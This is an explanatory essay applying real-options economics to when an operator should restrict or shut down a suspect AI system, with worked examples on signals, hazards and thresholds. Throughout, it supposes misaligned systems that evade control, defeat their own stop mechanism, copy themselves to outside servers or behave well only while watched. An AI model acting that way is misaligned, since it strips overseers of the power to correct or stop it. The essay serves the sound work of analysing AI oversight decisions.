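# Restricting or Shutting Down a Suspect AI System: What Real-Options Theory Says About Timing

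## The decision and the idea of option value

A suspect AI system is one that has given inconclusive evidence of possibly dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. For example, it may open connections that no task called for, or find a way around a limit on its permissions, and it may be unclear from the logs whether the cause is a software bug, a careless instruction, a malicious user or something the system picked up in training. The system may be serving the public, or it may still be in training or internal use. Its operator, or a government with authority over the operator, can leave it running, restrict it or shut it down. Real-options theory, a branch of economics that grew out of the pricing of financial options, deals with choices like this, where some steps are hard to reverse, the facts are uncertain and more may become known over time.

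Suppose an AI system with millions of users contacts outside servers overnight, and nobody at the developer can say why. Software companies have built products on the system, and a hospital group uses it to sort incoming messages. Someone has to decide today what to do. Switching it off would break the customers' products needlessly if the cause is harmless, and some of those customers would move to a competitor permanently. But if the system is dangerous, it might escape the developer's control on any day it keeps running. The engineers will probably know more by next week. AI developers faced versions of this choice several times in 2026.

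### What the operator can do

The choice is wider than on or off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and sorted the measures a developer can take against a model already in service into five kinds:

- limits on users, such as blocking a group whose accounts show signs of misuse;
- limits on the frequency of access, such as a cap on the number of prompts per hour;
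- limits on capabilities or features, such as a filter that catches outputs resembling malware;
- limits on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications like self-driving cars;
- shutdown, which ranges from pulling the model from the market, through cutting power to the machines that host it, to destroying it.

Every measure on the list except full shutdown is a partial restriction, and a developer can combine several. Full shutdown means stopping all operation of the system, whether or not the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for a possible restart. Withdrawing a model from the market is therefore only a partial restriction if the developer still runs it in-house. This distinction matters when the suspicion is about the model's own conduct rather than its customers' conduct.

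The paper uses two invented incidents to show when a company might restrict a model and when it might shut it down. In the first, a company raises its cap on prompts per hour, which makes it practical for users to build autonomous agents. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, spends several months identifying the culprits, and then lifts it. Restricting use is enough here because the agents depend on the higher cap. In the second incident, attackers use a leaked rival model to break through a company's output filters faster than the company can patch them. The company considers keeping the service open for a few trusted customers, but concludes that the attackers could break into those accounts too, and removes all access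 until it has fixed and tested the model. Both incidents assume that the company can switch the model off, an assumption that is least secure when the system itself is suspect.

None of these measures works once a model's weights are public, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models that people reach through an interface the developer controls, and they call restrictions on open models "largely unenforceable".

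### Closing a mine

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take some action in the world later. Exercising the option means taking that action. The standard example is a mine. If the price of gold falls below the cost of digging it out, a company that owns a gold mine can close it to end the operating losses. For a suspect AI system, the action is shutting it down.

*When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) sets out the model that economists use for this case. A mine can be open, temporarily shut or abandoned. The owner pays to maintain a shut mine and can pay more to reopen it, but cannot reopen an abandoned one. Shutting a mine is like switching off an AI model and storing its weights, while abandoning it is like deleting them. Because closing and reopening both cost money and the gold price may recover, a sensible owner does not close the mine as soon as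 it loses money. She keeps it open at a loss until the price falls to some threshold, which is lower when the gold price is more volatile.

Moel and Tufano checked these predictions against the records of 285 North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997. Owners behaved much as the model predicts, including in their tendency to keep open mines open and closed mines closed. Of these mines, 213 closed at least once, for reasons ranging from exhausted ore to floods, and 26 of those reopened. Owners attributed 86 closings to a low gold price, and 10 of those closings were followed by a reopening. Many closings came in 1997, the last year of the data, so some later reopenings are missing. Even so, owners seldom used the right to reopen in those years, which is a reason to be cautious about calling any shutdown temporary.

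The mine is a poor guide in one respect, because its owner can close it this year or next, whatever happens underground. The operator of an AI system can lose the power to shut it down, which is the technical, legal and practical ability to stop it at a given time. Expiry is the loss of that power before anyone has used it. A financial option's contract states the expiry date, but the operator of a suspect system does not know the date and may learn of it only afterwards.

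An AI system could itself end the option to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal side of halting AI agents, distinguishes such a system from ordinary machinery by its "capacity to model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it". The option could also expire in practice while the switch still works, if no executive would dare to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to grow less willing to withdraw a model as more customers adopt it for more sensitive work. They point out that nobody had yet come to depend on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was withdrawn after 16 hours, or Meta's Galactica, a model for scientific text that was withdrawn after three days.

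The hazard is the chance, in each period, that the operator loses control of the system, given that this has not happened yet. A steady hazard of one per cent a week comes to about a 41 per cent chance over a year. A signal is new evidence on whether the system is dangerous, such as the result of a test or an audit of its logs. Its quality depends on how often it misses a real danger and how often it raises a false alarm. Waiting gives the operator more signals, but it also prolongs exposure to the hazard and to whatever harm the system does in the meantime.

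### What it is worth to wait for information

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, with more information, instead of committing now. Environmental economists arrived at the idea before real-options theory existed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a proposal to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in its natural state, but that will become clearer with time.

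In a made-up example, developed land is worth 10, and wild land will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18 with equal chances, so 9 on average. A planner who goes by the average builds, because 10 is more than 9. A planner who waits to learn the wild land's value builds if it is 0 and leaves the land alone if it is 18, for an expected value of 14. The difference of 4 is the quasi-option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open when information is on its way. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity, which depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion, since the planner in the example cares only about averages and still does better by waiting.

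Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result in the same year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps more often than they should, and he called this the irreversibility effect.

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. If a year without the development costs 3, waiting is still better by 1; if it costs 5, the planner should build now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that people tend to confuse. The quasi-option value is the value of learning if one preserves, while the option value in the investment literature is the net value of preserving, including the value of learning. An argument that a restriction "preserves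 option value" may show that the quasi-option value is positive without showing that the restriction has positive net value.

Option value also has preconditions. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) compared the 1974 model with the theory of investment and found that option value is zero unless the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on what she learns.

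Both conditions hold almost by construction in the wild land example. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time, whatever anyone decides about the land. Much of the evidence about an AI system, however, comes from watching it work. An operator who shuts it down loses part of that evidence, and one who restricts it may see only the behaviour that the restriction allows.

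### Two kinds of irreversibility

A step is irreversible if it cannot be undone, or if undoing it is hard enough to affect the decision. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. In the wild land example, only development is irreversible, so the cautious choice is clear. With a suspect AI system, both shutting it down and leaving it running can have irreversible results. A shutdown can permanently destroy commercial and strategic value if customers rebuild on a competitor's product or a rival state takes the lead. Leaving the system running can lead to a loss of control, which cannot be undone and removes the option of shutting it down later.

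Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, analysed a problem with the same structure. A policy against pollution costs money that society cannot get back, which favours waiting, but the pollution does lasting damage, which favours acting now. In his example, the policy costs $2 billion and has a net benefit of $500 million on an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting ten years and then deciding is nevertheless better by $87 million, because the damage may prove mild and the policy unnecessary. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at one per cent a year instead of two, however, acting at once is better by $162 million. The best timing therefore depends on the sizes of the two irreversibilities, and comparing them for an AI system requires a numerical model.

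In Pindyck's example, more uncertainty strengthened the case for waiting. When he widened the range of possible damage but kept the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million, because waiting can avoid paying for a policy that turns out to be unnecessary. This result doesn't apply directly to AI, because his model assumes that society never loses the ability to act. Damage builds up during the delay, but society can still adopt the policy in year ten. If waiting can end the ability to act, the full severity of the bad case counts against waiting.

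A principle from legal thinking about precaution has a related difficulty, because it recommends flexibility without specifying which action preserves it. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while information comes in. For a forest, freezing the status quo means leaving the trees standing. For an AI system in wide use, it could mean leaving the service on, because that is the current state, or switching it off, because that stops events from progressing.

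### Whether a restriction keeps the choice open

A partial restriction looks like a good compromise. The operator gives up some revenue but keeps most customers, lowers the hazard, and can watch for a signal before deciding whether to shut the system down. In options terms, the lost revenue is the premium paid for the right to shut down later.

Restriction keeps the choice open only if the conditions that Fisher identified hold. The operator must still be able to shut the system down throughout the period of restriction, and the restricted system must yield evidence good enough to change the decision. Somebody must also act on that evidence, which the theory takes for granted. If any of these conditions fails, the operator has only postponed the decision, and shutdown may no longer be possible by the time they return to it. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, an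 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that delay sometimes does more than reduce the benefit of an action, because the action can become unavailable.

The term "real option" also may not fit this decision. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a 2004 warning from Adner and Levinthal that a decision taken in stages is a real option only if it comes with a credible right to act later, a limit on losses, and a real decision at the later date. The buyer of a stock option can lose only what they paid for it, but nobody has shown that the operator of a dangerous AI system has a similar limit on losses.

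People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to do on the day, and their answers fall into four positions:

- Keep the system running until the evidence is stronger, because a shutdown on weak evidence throws away value that may never come back.
- Shut it down at the first credible sign, because that is when the operator can be surest that the switch still works.
- Restrict it in steps, with triggers (conditions stated in advance that are meant to lead to a stronger measure), because limits reduce the danger while the evidence comes in.
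- Stop treating the decision as an option at all, because the right to act later may be fictitious and the possible loss has no known limit.

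## Calculating when to restrict and when to shut down

Much of the disagreement between these positions is about how likely the system is to be dangerous, how soon the operator could lose control of it, how much a shutdown would destroy, and how good the evidence will be when somebody has to decide. A small example helps show which of these quantities matter most. Its numbers are made up, so the ranking of the choices means less than the points at which it changes.

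### One period, then a decision

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a suspect AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend and may evade control to do so. Otherwise it is benign, and its odd behaviour had a harmless cause. The system earns 10 in the current period either way, and a benign system earns another 90 afterwards. Losing control of a misaligned system costs 1,000. Shutting the system down today is worth 0, because the operator gives up all the earnings and avoids all the danger.

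At full operation, a misaligned system has a hazard of 20 per cent in the current period. A partial restriction lowers that hazard to 2 per cent and the period's earnings to 4. The example assumes that a misaligned system will eventually escape control if it runs at full operation indefinitely, and that money earned later counts as much as money earned now.

An operator who commits today to running the system permanently can expect 10 now, 81 later (90 per cent of 90) and a loss of 100 (10 per cent of 1,000). The total is −9, so she should shut the system down instead.

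Now suppose that a perfect signal at the end of the period will reveal whether the system is misaligned. The operator can then shut down a misaligned system and keep a benign one, so only a loss of control during the period can hurt her. The expected loss at full operation is 10 per cent of 20 per cent of 1,000, or 20, and under restriction it is 2.

| Choice today | Earnings this period | Expected later earnings | Expected loss | Value |
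|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run for good | 10 | 81 | 100 | −9 |
| Run for one period, then decide on a perfect signal | 10 | 81 | 20 | 71 |
| Restrict for one period, then decide on a perfect signal | 4 | 81 | 2 | 83 |

The operator should switch the system off today if this is her only chance to decide, but she should keep it for at least another period if she can decide later. Restricting the system adds a further 12, because it reduces her expected loss by 18 and her earnings by 6.

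With a perfect signal, restriction is the best choice when the chance of misalignment is between about 3 and 85 per cent. Below that range, the operator does better to leave the system at full operation while she waits, because the danger is too small to justify losing 6. Restriction remains the best choice even when the system is far more likely than not to be misaligned because the example so far assumes that the operator will know for certain whether it is misaligned after one period at a 2 per cent hazard.

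The size of the loss from losing control also matters. If it is 10,000 instead of 1,000, one more period at full operation is worth −109, while restriction is still worth 65. Restriction is better than a final shutdown until the loss exceeds 42,500. Anyone who thinks the loss has no upper limit will therefore reject restriction however good the signal is, unless the hazard under restriction is exactly zero.

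### When the signal is weak

Nobody has a perfect test for misalignment, so suppose instead that the signal catches half of misaligned systems and never raises a false alarm. The operator shuts the system down if the alarm sounds. Otherwise she lifts the restriction and runs the system permanently, and any misaligned system the signal missed eventually causes her a loss of 1,000.

By the end of the restricted period, 0.2 percentage points of the original 10 per cent chance of misalignment have led to a loss of control. The signal misses half of the remaining 9.8 points, or 4.9. The value of restriction is therefore 4 − 2 + 81 − 49 = 34. Its advantage over one period at full operation also shrinks, from 12 to 3, because most of the expected loss now comes after the decision, from misaligned systems that the operator has wrongly cleared.

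The operator can also use this signal over a much narrower range of suspicion. If the initial chance of misalignment is above about 15.5 per cent, she should not return the system to full operation even if the alarm does not go off. With a perfect signal, she could return a benign system to full operation whatever her initial suspicion.

A test is useful only if its result can change the operator's choice at the end of the restricted period. With an expected gain of 90 if the system is aligned and an expected loss of 1,000 if it is misaligned, running it permanently is worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment is below 8.3 per cent. She started at 10 per cent, so without news she will shut it down. A clean result from the test that catches half of the dangerous cases lowers her estimate to about 5 per cent, and she keeps the system running. If the test catches only about 17 per cent of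 dangerous cases, a clean result leaves her estimate at 8.3 per cent, and with any weaker test she will shut the system down whatever the result.

Information has no value when no possible result would change the decision. Below the 17 per cent mark, the operator will shut the system down next period whatever the signal shows, so restricting it now only postpones the shutdown. All she gets for the extra exposure is one period of reduced earnings. She earns 4 and bears an expected loss of 2, so restriction is worth 2. If the hazard under restriction is 5 per cent instead of 2, restriction is worth −1, and the signal stops affecting the decision at about 15 per cent instead of 17.

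In Traeger's terms, the quasi-option value of restricting is 81 with the perfect signal, 32 with the signal that catches half, and zero when the signal is too weak to change the operator's decision. An operator who says that a restriction "buys time to learn" is claiming that this value is well above zero. She can check this before restricting the system by asking what result would make her shut it down, what result would make her reopen it, and whether the available tests could plausibly produce both.

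The same rule appears elsewhere in the options literature. In one version of Pindyck's two-period pollution example, the government can repeal its policy after ten years and recover part of the cost. If it can recover less than 62.5 per cent, it will not repeal the policy even when the damage turns out to be mild, so the right to repeal is worth nothing. If it can recover 90 per cent, the right is valuable enough to reverse his original result, making immediate action worth $98 million more than waiting. In the model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company adopting AI does better to run a pilot project than simply to wait exactly when the expected value of the capability the pilot builds exceeds its cost, so uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot.

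False alarms also reduce the value of a signal. In the example, each ten-point increase in the percentage of dangers missed lowers the signal's value to the operator by 9.8, and the same increase in the false alarm rate lowers it by 8.1. The two figures are close, even though a loss of control is more than ten times as bad as closing a benign system, because benign systems are nine times as common as misaligned ones and so give false alarms more chances to occur. The gap widens if a loss of control would be worse or the initial suspicion is higher.

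The absence of harm so far is also evidence. A period of full operation without harm lowers the estimated chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to about 8.2 per cent, just low enough to justify carrying on. A restricted period without harm lowers it only to 9.8 per cent, because a misaligned system would probably have stayed under control anyway. A month without harm under tight limits is therefore a weak reason to lift them.

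### Renewing the restriction

An operator who has no useful signal after one period may extend the restriction and look again later. In the example, another period earns 4 and carries an expected loss of about 2, so each extension looks worthwhile on its own. But if the system is misaligned, a 2 per cent hazard in each of twelve periods adds up to a 21.5 per cent chance of losing control, slightly more than the 20 per cent from a single period at full operation.

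The operator earns 48 over those twelve periods, compared with 10 for the single period at full operation. If the later earnings of 90 stay intact however long the restriction lasts, as the example assumes, she could keep renewing indefinitely and come out ahead of a shutdown. But if each restricted period drove away a twentieth of the system's future business, it would cost about another 4, and each renewal would lose about 2 unless it brought useful information. The arithmetic shows how quickly small hazards add up, but the size of the hazard for a real restricted system has to be estimated from evidence.

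*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies a similar test to pauses in AI development for safety research. In its model, a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe exactly when it removes more future hazard than developers incur during it. In one scenario, a pause at a milestone called the Automated Coder cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, and no later pause does better.

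That scenario assumes that safety knowledge carries over fully to more capable models. The paper also considers the case where knowledge loses value as capability advances. A later pause can then be better, because less development remains to make the knowledge outdated. An operator who keeps updating a suspect system during the restriction faces the same problem, since tests on the version that caused the alarm may be weak evidence about the version she eventually has to judge.

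The paper's test includes only the probability of catastrophe, but an operator also has to consider what the system is worth. The test compares pausing only with carrying on, so a restriction can easily pass it and still be worse than a shutdown.

### A shutdown that can be undone

The example has so far treated shutdown as final. Suppose the operator can switch the system off, keep its weights and restart it next period, but loses customers in the meantime, which reduces the system's later value to 80 per cent of what it would have been. During the shutdown she earns nothing and faces no hazard. With the same perfect signal, she restarts the system only if it is benign, so she expects 90 per cent of 72, which is 64.8.

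This is far better than the 0 from a final shutdown but worse than the 83 from restriction, and most of the gap comes from lost customers. If a loss of control would do 10,000 in damage, restriction is worth 65, about the same as the temporary shutdown. If the damage would be any higher, the temporary shutdown is better. Someone who expects damage far above 1,000 can therefore prefer to switch the system off today without believing that the suspicion is strong or that the system is worthless.

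The assumption that the signal is the same for both choices favours the shutdown, because a system that is switched off yields less evidence. If the signal catches only half of the dangerous cases, the temporary shutdown is worth 14.8, compared with 34 for restriction. For a restart to make sense, the signal must catch about 35 per cent of dangerous cases, roughly double the rate needed under restriction, because the system the operator would be restarting is worth less.

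### How strong should the evidence be?

The example has a single date for the later decision. In practice, evidence can arrive on any day, so the operator needs to know how bad it must be before she acts.

The standard answer comes from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982). McDonald and Siegel considered a firm that can build a project at any time for a fixed cost F. The finished project is worth V, which changes unpredictably, and the firm cannot undo the investment. They showed that the firm should usually wait until V is well above F, because V might still fall and a firm that has waited can then decide not to build. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the firm would build as soon as V exceeds F.

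Suppose the firm plans to build when V reaches some higher level C. Its profit will then be C − F, but it has to wait for that profit, and money in the future is worth less than money today. If V follows a random path with steady average growth and steady volatility, the right discount for the expected wait is (V/C)ᵇ. The plan is therefore worth (C − F) × (V/C)ᵇ. Raising C increases the profit but lengthens the wait, and the best compromise is

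C = F × b/(b − 1).

The exponent b is the solution greater than 1 of the equation ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb − r = 0, where σ is the volatility of V, α is its average growth rate and r is the discount rate. When V rises by 1 per cent, the value of the option rises by about b per cent. If the firm discounts the future heavily, or if V hardly moves, b is large and the threshold b/(b − 1) is close to 1. If V fluctuates a lot, b is close to 1 and the threshold is high.

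In this example, the discount rate and the payout rate are both 4 per cent. The payout rate is the share of the finished project's value that its owner would receive each year, which the firm forgoes by waiting. It equals r − α, so average growth is zero here. With volatility of 20 per cent, the equation reduces to b(b − 1) = 2, which gives b = 2 and a threshold of 2.0, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

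McDonald and Siegel (1986) apply the same analysis to scrapping a project, where the owner gives up the project's value in return for its scrap value. An operator who shuts down a suspect AI system gives up the value of continued operation and avoids the harm the system might do. The threshold then applies to the ratio of the expected harm avoided to the value given up.

In the worked example, a final shutdown avoids an expected harm of 100 and gives up 91, a ratio of 1.1. An operator using a cost-benefit test would shut the system down, but with a threshold of 2.0 she would wait until the expected harm reached 182. The threshold is higher because it is calculated on the assumption that she will keep learning and can still act on what she learns.

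### When the option can vanish

McDonald and Siegel also examined an opportunity that can become worthless without warning, for instance because a rival brings out a better product. If this happens at an average rate of λ a year, the only change to the equation is that r becomes r + λ, so the possibility of losing the option has the same effect as greater impatience.

For the operator of a suspect system, λ is the rate at which the power to shut it down expires. With the figures above, a rate of 10 per cent a year lowers the threshold from 2.0 to about 1.46, and a rate of 50 per cent a year, or roughly one per cent a week, lowers it to about 1.21. Even at the higher rate, the operator should wait until expected harm exceeds the value given up by about a fifth.

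A volatility of 20 per cent is modest for a suspect AI system, since one audit or one incident could double the estimate of harm overnight. The same equation gives these thresholds for higher volatility:

| Volatility of expected harm | No expiry | Expiry at 10% a year | Expiry at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| 50% | 4.92 | 2.49 | 1.61 |
| 100% | 14.43 | 5.39 | 2.53 |

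The lower rows support waiting only if high volatility means plenty of useful news. Volatility here corresponds to the signal in the worked example. If expected harm has no trend and no news is coming, volatility is zero and the threshold is 1, so the operator should shut down as soon as expected harm exceeds the value given up. An operator who is very uncertain about the danger but cannot reduce that uncertainty should use a threshold of 1 rather than the one in the bottom row.

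A restriction also changes the threshold. If it lowers the expiry rate from 50 to 10 per cent a year, the threshold at 20 per cent volatility rises from 1.21 to 1.46, so an operator who trusts her restriction should demand stronger evidence before shutting down. If her trust is misplaced, the hazard is higher than she believes and she waits longer than she should.

### What the formula leaves out

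McDonald and Siegel assume that the event which destroys the option is unrelated to the project's value, but with a suspect AI system the two are closely connected. In the worked example, only a misaligned system poses any hazard of escape. The cases where the evidence would eventually have crossed the threshold are therefore the ones where the option is most likely to disappear first. Using a single average value of λ ignores this connection and makes waiting look safer than it is.

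An investor who waits risks, at worst, missing a good project, but an operator who waits may lose the power to shut the system down and suffer the catastrophe that a shutdown would have prevented. The formula accounts for this only if the expected harm in the ratio includes the chance of losing control during the wait. An estimate that covers only the harm after some future review date is too low, and an operator who uses it will wait too long.

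The formula also leaves out known deadlines. McDonald and Siegel call this an important omission and explain that an option with a fixed end date usually has no exact solution, so economists have to work backwards from that date by computer. On the last day, waiting is no longer possible, so any excess of V over F is enough to justify acting. If a developer has agreed to deliver a model's weights to a customer on the first of next month, the threshold for a shutdown should fall towards 1 as that date approaches, even if no new evidence comes in.

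More uncertainty does not always favour waiting. McDonald and Siegel note that Brock, Rothschild and Stiglitz found that greater volatility can reduce the value of the option when a project's value can hit a floor from which it never recovers, and that floor is close enough to the current value. McDonald and Siegel add that risk aversion can also reverse the usual effect of volatility. Both results are reasons to distrust any general claim that an uncertain operator should wait.

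Finally, in the threshold formula the decision-maker can only act or wait, and evidence arrives at the same rate either way. A restriction can reduce both the danger and the flow of evidence. The worked example can represent this by giving the restricted system a weaker signal, but the formula cannot.

### Two irreversibilities in one model

The published model closest to the operator's problem is in Pindyck (1998), *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. As in the two-period pollution example, the government weighs the sunk (unrecoverable) cost of a policy against the lasting damage from pollution, but here it can act on any date. The pollutant builds up from steady emissions and decays slowly, while the annual damage from each ton changes unpredictably.

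In Pindyck's numerical example, the policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The discount rate is 4 per cent and the pollutant decays at 2 per cent a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the policy is worth adopting once each ton does $16 of damage a year. The options calculation, with volatility of 20 per cent, raises that threshold to $32. The factor of two is b/(b − 1) again, with the same inputs as before. Damage is now $20 a ton, which is enough to justify acting now under the ordinary test but not under the options calculation.

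The permanence of the damage and the permanence of the cost enter the calculation in different places, so one does not cancel out the other. Slower decay makes each ton more harmful over its lifetime, which lowers the $16 starting point but leaves the factor of two unchanged. If the pollutant never decayed, the ordinary threshold would be $10.67 and Pindyck's would be $21.33, so the government in his example should still wait a little longer.

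In Pindyck's model, uncertainty leads to delay because adopting the policy commits society to a different path for all later years, whereas a short delay adds only a little more pollution. This reasoning applies fairly well to some suspect AI systems. If the worry is that a model gives slightly biased advice, another week of operation adds only a week's worth of bad advice. The reasoning does not apply to a system that might copy itself to outside servers tonight, because one more day of operation could bring the entire loss.

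Pindyck describes a pollution model by Narain and Fisher in which a catastrophe can strike at random and permanently destroy everything of value, and becomes more likely as pollution accumulates. He considers the effect of this kind of uncertainty very limited because it only raises the effective discount rate. McDonald and Siegel's vanishing option works the same way. But in the expiry figures above, raising the discount rate has little effect only when the hazard is small. A hazard of 50 per cent a year removes most of the margin that justifies waiting.

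Pindyck's two-period model also applies to partial measures, because it lets the government choose how far to cut emissions, with each further ton costing more to eliminate than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting ten years and then cutting a lot or hardly at all, depending on the damage, is better by $68 million than making a partial cut immediately. If the first ton costs $1,000, the immediate partial cut is better by $76 million. By analogy, an AI operator should impose cheap restrictions at once and can hold back expensive ones until she knows more.

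In the continuous version of the model, the government can tighten its policy gradually. Each additional cut has its own threshold, and uncertainty multiplies every threshold by the same factor. Pindyck assumes that cuts are permanent, but an AI operator can lift a rate limit the next day. The factor arises because the government cannot recover its costs, so it should be smaller for restrictions that are easy to remove.

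Some of Pindyck's mathematics was wrong. Framstad (2011) showed in *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* that the solution fails when damage rises with the square of the amount of pollution. Framstad also fully proved the solution for the simpler case in which damage is proportional to pollution, which is the source of the $16 and $32 thresholds. In *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011) traced the error in two of Pindyck's papers and replaced the faulty formulas with numerical solutions. The two-period calculations do not use those formulas.

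Whether sunk costs or irreversible damage has the larger effect on timing depends on the case. *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims and Finnoff, 2016) reports that in pollution models the effect of sunk costs is often larger, which favors waiting. It then re-examines that result with a tipping point that triggers the irreversible damage. A tipping point resembles a loss of control more closely than slow accumulation does, so an operator should not assume that the usual result holds for her system.

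Pindyck also assumes that the government can measure the current state of the environment at every moment and is uncertain only about the future. Garcia, writing on the same timing problem, calls this a strong assumption even for environmental policy. The operator of a suspect AI system does not know whether the system is misaligned today, and a misaligned system may behave well because someone is watching.

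## The case for keeping the system running until the evidence is stronger

On this view, shutdown is the irreversible step. An operator who leaves a suspect AI system running today can still switch it off tomorrow, but if she switches it off, she may never win back the customers who leave or her lead over a rival. Even if she expects the system to do more harm than good, she can still have a reason to wait, provided that restarting it would be expensive.

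### Why a firm rides out losses

Firms often stay open while they lose money. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled a firm whose selling price moves at random. The firm pays a one-off cost to enter the market and may pay another to leave. Because an active firm can leave and an idle firm can enter, the value of each option depends on the value of the other.

The solution is a pair of trigger prices. An idle firm enters only when the price exceeds its running cost by more than the interest on the entry cost. An active firm leaves only when the price falls below its running cost by more than the interest on the exit cost. Between the two triggers, an active firm keeps operating even at a loss, and an idle firm stays out even if it could make an operating profit.

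Suppose running the firm costs 100 a year, closing it is free, and revenue has no trend. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent, as in the earlier threshold examples, Dixit's model gives these triggers:

| Cost of restarting | Yearly revenue at which the firm closes | Yearly revenue at which it reopens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 87 | 116 |
| 100 | 75 | 142 |
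| 500 | 65 | 195 |
| Restart impossible | 50 | Never |

A restart cost of 10, about five weeks of running costs, is enough to make the owner accept losses of up to 13 a year. Dixit also found a significant effect even when the unrecoverable costs were small. If the owner can never restart, she should stay open until she is losing 50 a year, because staying open preserves her chance to benefit if revenue recovers. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses this theory to explain why real firms absorb operating losses for long periods, and the gold mine owners in Moel and Tufano's data behaved similarly.

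For a suspect AI system, the loss is the amount by which its expected harm exceeds its value to the operator. A failed test or an unexplained connection can push expected harm above that value while the loss is still small enough that the operator should do nothing. The harder the system would be to restart, the larger the loss she should accept before acting. An operator who can store the weights and keep most of her customers during a pause is near the top of the table, so this argument gives her little reason to tolerate bad news.

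### The bad news principle

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) studied firms deciding whether to make an irreversible investment now or wait for more information. His bad news principle is that, for a given current return, a firm's willingness to invest now depends only on how bad the possible bad news is, not on how good the possible good news is.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains the principle by comparing a firm that invests now with one that waits until the outlook improves. If it improves, both firms own the project from then on and earn the same profits. The choice between investing now and waiting therefore depends only on what happens before the good news arrives, including the possibility that it never does.

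Bernanke's 1980 working paper of the same title turns this into a rule. The firm multiplies the probability that the next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake by the expected size of that mistake. It should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the result.

When a shutdown is irreversible, waiting is valuable because the operator may learn that the system is safe. If the evidence gets worse, an operator who waited can still shut the system down, with much the same result as if she had acted at once. If the evidence clears the system, that is bad news for an operator who has already shut it down, because she has destroyed something valuable that the one who waited still has.

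In the earlier worked example with a perfect signal, the expected gain from waiting is 81, because there is a 90 per cent chance of saving later earnings of 90. Waiting also costs 10, because the expected loss of 20 exceeds the period's earnings of 10. The net gain is 71, as shown in the earlier table.

If losing control caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the gain from waiting would still be 81, but the loss from delay would rise to 190, so the operator should shut the system down at once. With a perfect signal, the severity of a disaster is a reason to hurry only if the disaster could happen during the wait. This is the best available reply to the claim that the stakes are too high to wait.

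Bernanke's working paper also suggests when waiting is most valuable. He pictures an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, to which each new observation adds one marble. If the urn holds two of each colour, one more white marble raises the white share from 50 to 60 per cent. If it holds 200 of each, one more marble barely changes the share. Suspicion based on a single incident is like the small urn, because the next few observations could change the estimate a lot. The case for waiting is therefore strongest just after the first alarm, provided the operator will learn more soon.

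### How much one alarm proves

Suppose 1 in 100 AI systems is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe systems. Only 90 of the 585 flagged systems, about 15 per cent, are dangerous. An operator who shuts down every flagged system will shut down five or six safe ones for each dangerous one.

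Frequent testing makes false alarms more of a problem. If an operator runs this test every week and the false alarms are independent, a safe system has about a 93 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year. An operator who permanently shut down each system at its first alarm would shut down nearly every safe one.

But a 15 per cent chance of danger may still justify a shutdown. In the earlier example, running the system permanently was worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment was below 8.3 per cent. With those stakes, an operator who had to make a final decision after one alarm should shut the system down.

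The case for waiting depends on what a second test could add. If its error rates are the same as the first test's and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 81 of the 90 dangerous systems and about 25 of the 495 safe ones. A system that fails both tests has about a 77 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with about 2 per cent for one that passes the second. The operator then has good reason to shut down a system that fails both tests and keep running one that passes the second.

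With the earlier stakes and a hazard of 20 per cent at full operation, waiting one period for the second test is worth about 39 per flagged system, compared with 0 for a final shutdown. Restricting the system during that period is worth about 58 if the test works equally well on a restricted system. These figures support waiting for the second test, but they do not show that the system should stay at full operation in the meantime.

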